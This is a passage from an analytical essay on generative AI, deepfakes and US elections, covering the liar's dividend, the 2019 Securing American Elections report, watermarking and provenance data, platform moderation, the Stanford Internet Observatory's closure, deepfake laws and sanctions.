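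His host, Russ Altman, suggested that some extra scepticism might be healthy, but Persily disagreed. He said that most of the information people encounter in daily life is true, so general suspicion makes them wrong more often and makes decisions harder. They then fall back on the sources their own side trusts, and Democrats and Republicans lose any shared authority that could settle a question of fact.

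In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had attended, and many had published their own pictures. In September 2025 reporters asked him about a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated that it was real, and added that if something really bad happened he might just have to blame AI.

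It is less clear whether the tactic works. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support among people who had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed among those who had watched a video of it.

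The evidence for Persily's ranking is weaker than his confidence suggests. He was giving an expert's impression of 2024, and he offered no count of false denials to compare with the count of deepfakes. The experiments support him for text, which politicians could deny long before AI. But the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when most people had good reason to trust video. I would not expect video to be as effective against false denials if someone repeated the experiments today, now that anyone can generate a realistic clip in a minute or two.

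Persily's concern also fits McFaul's account of Russia better than the fear of deepfakes does. If the aim is to convince people that nobody can know the truth, a fake still helps even when journalists expose it the next day. The Russians who filmed election fraud in 2011 needed other Russians to believe their videos, and a government facing the same evidence now could call it AI-made. McFaul has not drawn this connection in his published remarks on the 2011 protests, but making such denials plausible may be the most serious way generative AI could help the autocrats he writes about.

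### How much 2024 can tell us

The small effects measured in 2024 don't rule out larger ones from stronger models. That year's video generators produced short clips with visible flaws, and campaigns were still learning to use them. The reviews also covered mostly viral public posts, because researchers could not see private messages or conversations with chatbots. Detector Media's *Foreign Affairs*, a Ukrainian summary of a November 2025 article in that magazine, reports the authors' view that China and Russia already use generative models for personalised disinformation and that American institutions are not ready for it.

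"No measurable effect" is also a weak finding when a tiny effect could matter. Suppose a propagandist's chatbots reached 5% of voters and switched 2% of those voters from one candidate to the other. One voter in a thousand would switch, which would change the margin by 0.2 percentage points. No poll could detect that. Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.9 points in 2024, so a shift of that size would not have changed the result there, but one five times as large against him would have.

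A weakness of this reply is that it can be used to excuse any failure of the prediction. People warned before 2024 that deepfakes would disrupt elections that year, and they were mostly wrong. Better models improve the quality of propaganda, but quality doesn't seem to have been what limited its effect, and voters' attention remains scarce however good the models get. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were only modestly more persuasive, and that training and instructions mattered more.

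Chatbots that people already use could change this. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that about 13% of eligible voters had used one to look for political information around the 2024 general election. They found that these people learned about as much as people who searched the web, so the immediate effect was benign. But these voters had chosen to ask a chatbot about politics and were ready to read a long answer. A propagandist who could influence that answer, by planting material for the chatbot to find or by pressuring the company that runs it, would no longer have to compete for their attention.

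## Disclosure, platform rules and government action

### McFaul's 2019 report

The fullest set of remedies linked to McFaul appeared in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. *Securing American Elections* (McFaul, 2019) was offered as a "partial substitute" for the independent commission on Russian interference that Washington never set up. McFaul edited the report and was one of its fourteen authors. It contains 45 recommendations for Congress and the technology companies to carry out before the 2020 presidential election.

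| Chapter | Authors | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Russia's aims and actions in 2016 | McFaul, Bronte Kass | None |
| 2. Election infrastructure | Herbert Lin, Alex Stamos, Nate Persily, Andrew Grotto | Paper records of votes, audits, regular security funding |
| 3. Foreign political advertising | Persily, Stamos | Ban on foreign-funded election advertisements online, public archives of advertisements |
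| 4. Foreign state media | Persily, Megan Metzger, Zachary Krowitz | On-screen notices naming the government behind a broadcaster |
| 5. State disinformation | Stamos, Sergey Sanovich, Grotto, Allison Berke | Labels on synthetic media, shared data on threats, access for researchers |
| 6. Foreign contacts of candidates | McFaul, Grotto, Stamos | Disclosure of foreign consultants, business interests and meetings |
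| 7. International norms | Eileen Donahoe, Toomas Ilves, Chris Painter, Sanovich, Larry Diamond, Grotto, Metzger | Party pledges against disinformation, cooperation among democracies |
| 8. Deterrence | Lin, Painter, Grotto | Penalties announced in advance, continuous disruption of attackers |

According to an endnote, the authors do not necessarily endorse recommendations outside their own chapters, so McFaul's own proposals are the four in chapter 6. None of them deals with faked media. He and his co-authors wanted foreign consultants to register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. They also wanted candidates to publish their tax returns and their contacts with foreign governments, and a president-elect to get the outgoing administration's approval before meeting foreign officials. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *'Securing American Elections'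 Report Offers a Policy Road Map* (2019) describes a ban on foreign consultants, but the chapter calls only for registration and disclosure in their case.

In chapter 5, Stamos and his co-authors called automatic labels on synthetic video "the minimum level of due diligence" for large video sites.

McFaul does not seem to have proposed a rule for AI-made election material since then. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, in *Autocrats vs. Democrats* he wants more openness about Chinese and Russian activity inside the United States and closer scrutiny of covert influence. He also criticises the second Trump administration for cutting work against disinformation, and he warns against treating people of Chinese or Russian origin as suspects. He and his co-authors made a similar point about the internment of Japanese Americans in chapter 6 of the 2019 report.

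### Advertisers and state broadcasters

Russian operators spent a little over $100,000 on more than 3,500 Facebook and Instagram advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. Most were about guns, immigration, policing and other divisive issues, and did not mention a candidate. Persily and Stamos therefore wanted to ban foreign-funded online advertisements on national issues, as well as those naming a candidate or party, in the 60 days before an election. The FEC would draw up the list of issues.

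The ban on issue advertisements is the harder part legally. In *Bluman v. FEC*, a 2011 decision that the Supreme Court later affirmed, federal judges upheld the ban on foreigners spending for or against a candidate, but they read the law as not restricting issue advocacy.

Persily and Stamos also supported the Honest Ads Act, a bill from Klobuchar and Senator Mark Warner that would create a public archive of political advertisements showing who paid for each one, how much they paid, and how many people saw it. They wanted any advertisement from a front group to identify the people behind the group, such as its five largest funders, though they admitted that a shell company could still hide the real source. Congress never passed the bill. The FEC, which would have handled much of the work, lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could no longer penalise anyone.

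Labels on state media have a mixed record. In June 2018 *In the NOW*, an RT video outlet, tried to run a Facebook ad without the required "Paid for by" line. Facebook removed the ad, and the outlet stopped advertising there rather than disclose its funding. Facebook banned the page in February 2019, then restored it once it named its funder. By then news coverage of the dispute had made the page more popular.

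Persily, Metzger and Krowitz proposed that outlets registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people working for foreign governments to declare it, should carry a notice on every broadcast. They did not want to ban RT, because Americans may have a constitutional right to watch it and Moscow would probably retaliate against American media. According to an American indictment from September 2024, RT later avoided such notices by hiding its involvement. Two RT employees allegedly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published unlabelled videos by well-known American commentators.

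### Labels and provenance data on AI-made content

Labeling AI-made content requires a way to identify it. One technique is provenance data, a signed record attached to a file. When someone exports a picture from a participating program, the program records how the picture was made, computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. A platform can then check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which will not match the original if someone has altered the picture since.

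A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In a common design for text, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then nudges the model towards one half. A person writing 200 words would pick 100 from the favoured halves, give or take 7. If 140 words in a passage that long come from the favoured halves, whoever holds the key can be almost certain that the model wrote it, though a reader would notice nothing odd.

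Both techniques are easy to evade. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points out that a screenshot or a phone recording removes provenance data, that people can break watermarks, and that some models add neither. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether content is AI-generated. A propagandist can run an open model with the watermark switched off, and some have taken similar precautions. According to the US Treasury, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that made AI disinformation about the 2024 election, kept its AI tools on its own server so that foreign hosting companies couldn't block them.

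Partial labelling can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning.

A video's label also doesn't carry over to chatbot answers that repeat the video's claims. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the Talarico video. Someone who asked a chatbot about Talarico might never have seen the video or any label on it.

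Provenance data is probably more useful for showing that real footage is real. A campaign or a news agency can sign what it films, which makes it harder for others to falsely claim that the footage is AI-generated. In Argentina in 2023, recordings surfaced in which Carlos Melconian, a candidate's choice for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs for sex. His party suggested that the recordings were AI-generated, and nobody has established whether they were. Signing would have helped less in this case, because people who secretly record powerful people often have reason to avoid anything that could identify their device.

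### Removal by platforms

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-NATO party, appeared to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers soon doubted it because the phrasing and sound were odd. But Meta's policy on manipulated media covered video, not audio, and Slovakia's 48-hour silence before the vote kept the press from spreading the correction widely. Meta extended its labels to audio and images in 2024.

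Gaps in a platform's policy are easier to fix than errors in applying it. Stamos and his co-authors warned in 2019 that platforms could not rely on AI alone and would need moderators who know the local language, as well as quick appeals. At the April 2024 Stanford roundtable described by the Hoover Institution, Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti of the Cyber Policy Center showed European diplomats an AI moderation tool called CoPE. A moderator gives CoPE a written policy and a post, and within seconds it returns a 1 if the post breaks the policy and a 0 if it doesn't. When Chakrabarti deleted immigration status from a hate-speech policy, CoPE's answer for an anti-immigrant comment changed from 1 to 0.

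CoPE's developers put its accuracy at about 85%. If it were right 85% of the time both on posts that break a policy and on posts that don't, then in a million posts with 1,000 violations, it would catch 850 violations and wrongly flag about 150,000 other posts. CoPE only compares a post with a policy, so it also cannot tell whether a video is genuine.

Florence G'sell, a law professor visiting Stanford from France, is more hopeful about detection. In The Stanford Daily's *AI literacy is vital to combat disinformation and preserve trust in democracy* (2024), she says platforms have successfully used newer AI models to find and combat AI-made content. Outsiders can hardly check this, because even a platform that knows what it caught doesn't know how much it missed.

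Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford's business school, worries about the power that such decisions give to companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI and Democracy* (2023) announced a November 2023 event where he and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago presented a white paper on generative AI in the 2024 election. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Panel* (2023), Bueno de Mesquita feared a convincing last-minute smear. Hall agreed that the threats were serious but also saw uses for AI, such as chatbots that explain a party's policies and cheap outreach for campaigns with little money. In the longer term, he feared that a few companies would decide which information counts as true.

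Hall's concern is a good argument against making platforms remove more political content. Labeling gives the companies less power than removal does, since people can still see the post and judge it for themselves.

### Researchers and the Stanford Internet Observatory

Outside researchers can check what platforms miss if they have data and funding, and both became scarcer in 2024. The Stanford Internet Observatory, part of the Cyber Policy Center at FSI, opened in 2019 and published influential studies of false information during elections. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person team was breaking up and would do no more election research. Alex Stamos was still its director when he addressed senators on generative AI and elections on 8 November 2023 (Stamos, 2023, *Written Statement of Alex Stamos*). He left the post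 later that month. Renée DiResta, the research director, left in June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)* denies that the university dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure. It says the observatory's founding grants were running out and promises further research on misinformation around the 2024 election.

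The group certainly faced pressure. A House subcommittee under the Republican Jim Jordan alleged that academics, agencies and technology companies had colluded to suppress conservative speech, which the accused denied. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries. Stanford complained, in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2024), that such actions "chill freedom of inquiry". Both explanations may be true, because donors have good reason to avoid a group that attracts lawsuits. McFaul directed FSI at the time but does not seem to have commented publicly on the closing.

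In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the tool that Stamos and his co-authors had singled out in 2019 as a source of data for researchers. X had already ended free access to most of its data. Researchers could still study X's Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts, because the company publishes them. A little over 1% of more than 300,000 notes from the year after ChatGPT's launch mentioned AI, according to Brookings. That figure measures how often users raised the subject and excludes fakes that nobody noticed.

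In 2019 Stamos and his co-authors wanted Congress to require archives of political advertisements and to protect platforms that share removed disinformation with researchers. European Union law now lets approved researchers obtain platform data, but American researchers still depend mostly on what the companies choose to release.

### Election deepfake laws

Klobuchar, who called for limits on fake advertisements when she appeared with McFaul in 2023, has two main federal bills on the subject. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election. It exempts satire and would let a candidate sue for damages or ask a judge to stop the distribution. She introduced it in September 2023 with another Democrat and two Republicans, which Stars and Stripes (2024) described as a sign of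 "bipartisan determination". Her AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a notice on political advertisements made substantially with AI.

Klobuchar also led a Senate hearing on AI and elections that month, and its topics included new powers for the FEC, according to Miller (2023) in *Transcript*. A Senate committee approved both bills in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on them before that Congress ended. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025, and it does not appear to have become law. The FEC declined to write its own rule and decided in September 2024 that existing law against fraudulently impersonating a candidate applies regardless of the technology used.

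Congress addressed a narrower problem in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which Klobuchar sponsored with the Republican Ted Cruz. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Courts protect political speech much more strongly, so the act is a poor guide to what Congress could do about campaign deepfakes.

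States have moved faster. A speaker at an Aspen Digital event early in the 2024 campaign counted 52 bills on election deepfakes in 32 states, and by late 2025 about 28 states had a law. Most of these laws require a label, but Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes close to an election.

In Texas, it has been a crime since 2019 to make a deceptive deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or sway the result. The Talarico video appeared within those 30 days. To use the law, a prosecutor would have to show that the video is a deepfake, identify the maker and bring that person before a Texas court. The last step is nearly impossible if the maker is in Russia.

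Even an American who admits responsibility may escape conviction. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, was easy to identify because phone companies keep records and he confessed. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but for disguising the caller's number, not for cloning a voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

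California passed the most ambitious laws in September 2024. One made it illegal to knowingly spread deceptive election content with malice in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it the day it took effect. The law allowed satire only with a label, in lettering so large that it would have filled the whole screen in his video. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down two of the California laws, including this one, which he held violated the First Amendment.

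The other law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after users reported it. Mendez held that this conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A third California law, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements, was not part of the case. Disclosure rules like this one have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. Even in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let corporations spend money on elections, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one.

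Kohls had less success in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend the state's ban, partly because his videos were clearly labelled as parody and so he faced little risk of prosecution. The case is better known for the state's expert witness, Jeff Hancock, the Stanford professor who had taken over the Internet Observatory. He had used ChatGPT to help draft a sworn statement on the dangers of deepfakes, and the judge excluded the statement because it cited articles that did not exist.

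Platforms have free-speech rights of their own. At the April 2024 roundtable, the speakers discussed Florida and Texas laws that limited what platforms could remove, and Persily joked that some content might soon be "mandatory in Florida, illegal in Europe, and optional everywhere else". That July the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but most justices treated a platform's choices about what to show as protected expression. A state law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes could therefore be challenged under the First Amendment as well as Section 230. Section 230 much less clearly protects a company when its own chatbot repeats a false story, because the law covers information that somebody else provides.

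### An independent regulator, civic norms or a ban

G'sell told the roundtable that regulating AI is "hard, complicated, difficult to enforce" and can hold back innovation, and that penalties may be too small. She also said industry cannot regulate itself, and she favoured a competent independent authority. Persily and Stamos had put more trust in industry in 2019, when they suggested that Congress might approve a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The EU's representative in San Francisco, Gerard de Graaf, complained that the city's food trucks face more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic.

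An independent authority makes sense for checking whether platforms follow their own policies. Letting it decide which political claims are deceptive would be riskier, because whoever appoints its members could use that power against opponents.

Donahoe, who runs Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator, puts more weight on culture. According to GZERO Media's *Artificial intelligence and the importance of civics*, she thinks society has done too little on norms and civic education. She was undecided when asked whether governments should ban AI. She understood why people like Diamond, a Stanford scholar of democracy, want to stop AI before it ruins democracy, but she believed OpenAI's founders were genuinely committed to humanity's future. That is a weak reason to reject a ban, since the founders' sincerity has little effect on how other people use the technology.

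GZERO does not quote Diamond, and one line about his view is weak evidence that he wants a general ban. In 2019 he, Donahoe and five others made a milder proposal in chapter 7, that parties and candidates agree not to produce or spread fabricated material. Such an agreement has no penalty, so it works only while both parties think that breaking it would lose them votes. The Republican Senate committee apparently saw little risk of that when it put an AI-generated Chuck Schumer in an advertisement in 2025.

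### Sanctions and deterrence

Lin, Painter and Grotto argued in 2019 that Russia kept interfering because the consequences were so minor. They wanted the president to announce penalties in advance, impose them promptly and lift them when the interference stopped, since Moscow would otherwise gain nothing by stopping. The penalties could be unrelated to the offence, such as travel restrictions or the release of true information about corrupt officials. They also supported mandatory sanctions along the lines of the DETER Act, a bill that Marco Rubio co-sponsored as a senator but Congress never passed.

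MIT Technology Review wrote in *US elections are still far too vulnerable to attack* (2019) that the report's domestic proposals make sense but would not stop foreign hackers and trolls. Painter told the magazine that the United States had not taken "a systematic approach to going after our adversaries".

The great advantage of sanctions is that nobody has to decide what Americans may say or see. McFaul has also favoured sanctions on Russian propagandists through the working group he coordinates, though the group's argument was about the war in Ukraine. But sanctions depend on knowing who was responsible, which takes time. The Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on 31 December 2024, eight weeks after the election. It accused the organisation of using AI to fill a network of imitation news sites and of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. Sanctions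 may also have little effect on officers of a Moscow propaganda group, who probably have few American assets to lose.

In 2025 the Trump administration ended much of the government's work to identify and punish such operations. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct similar to traditional espionage. Rubio, by then secretary of state, closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of censoring Americans. The people who made the Talarico video in October 2026 therefore had less reason to fear exposure or punishment than their predecessors two years earlier.
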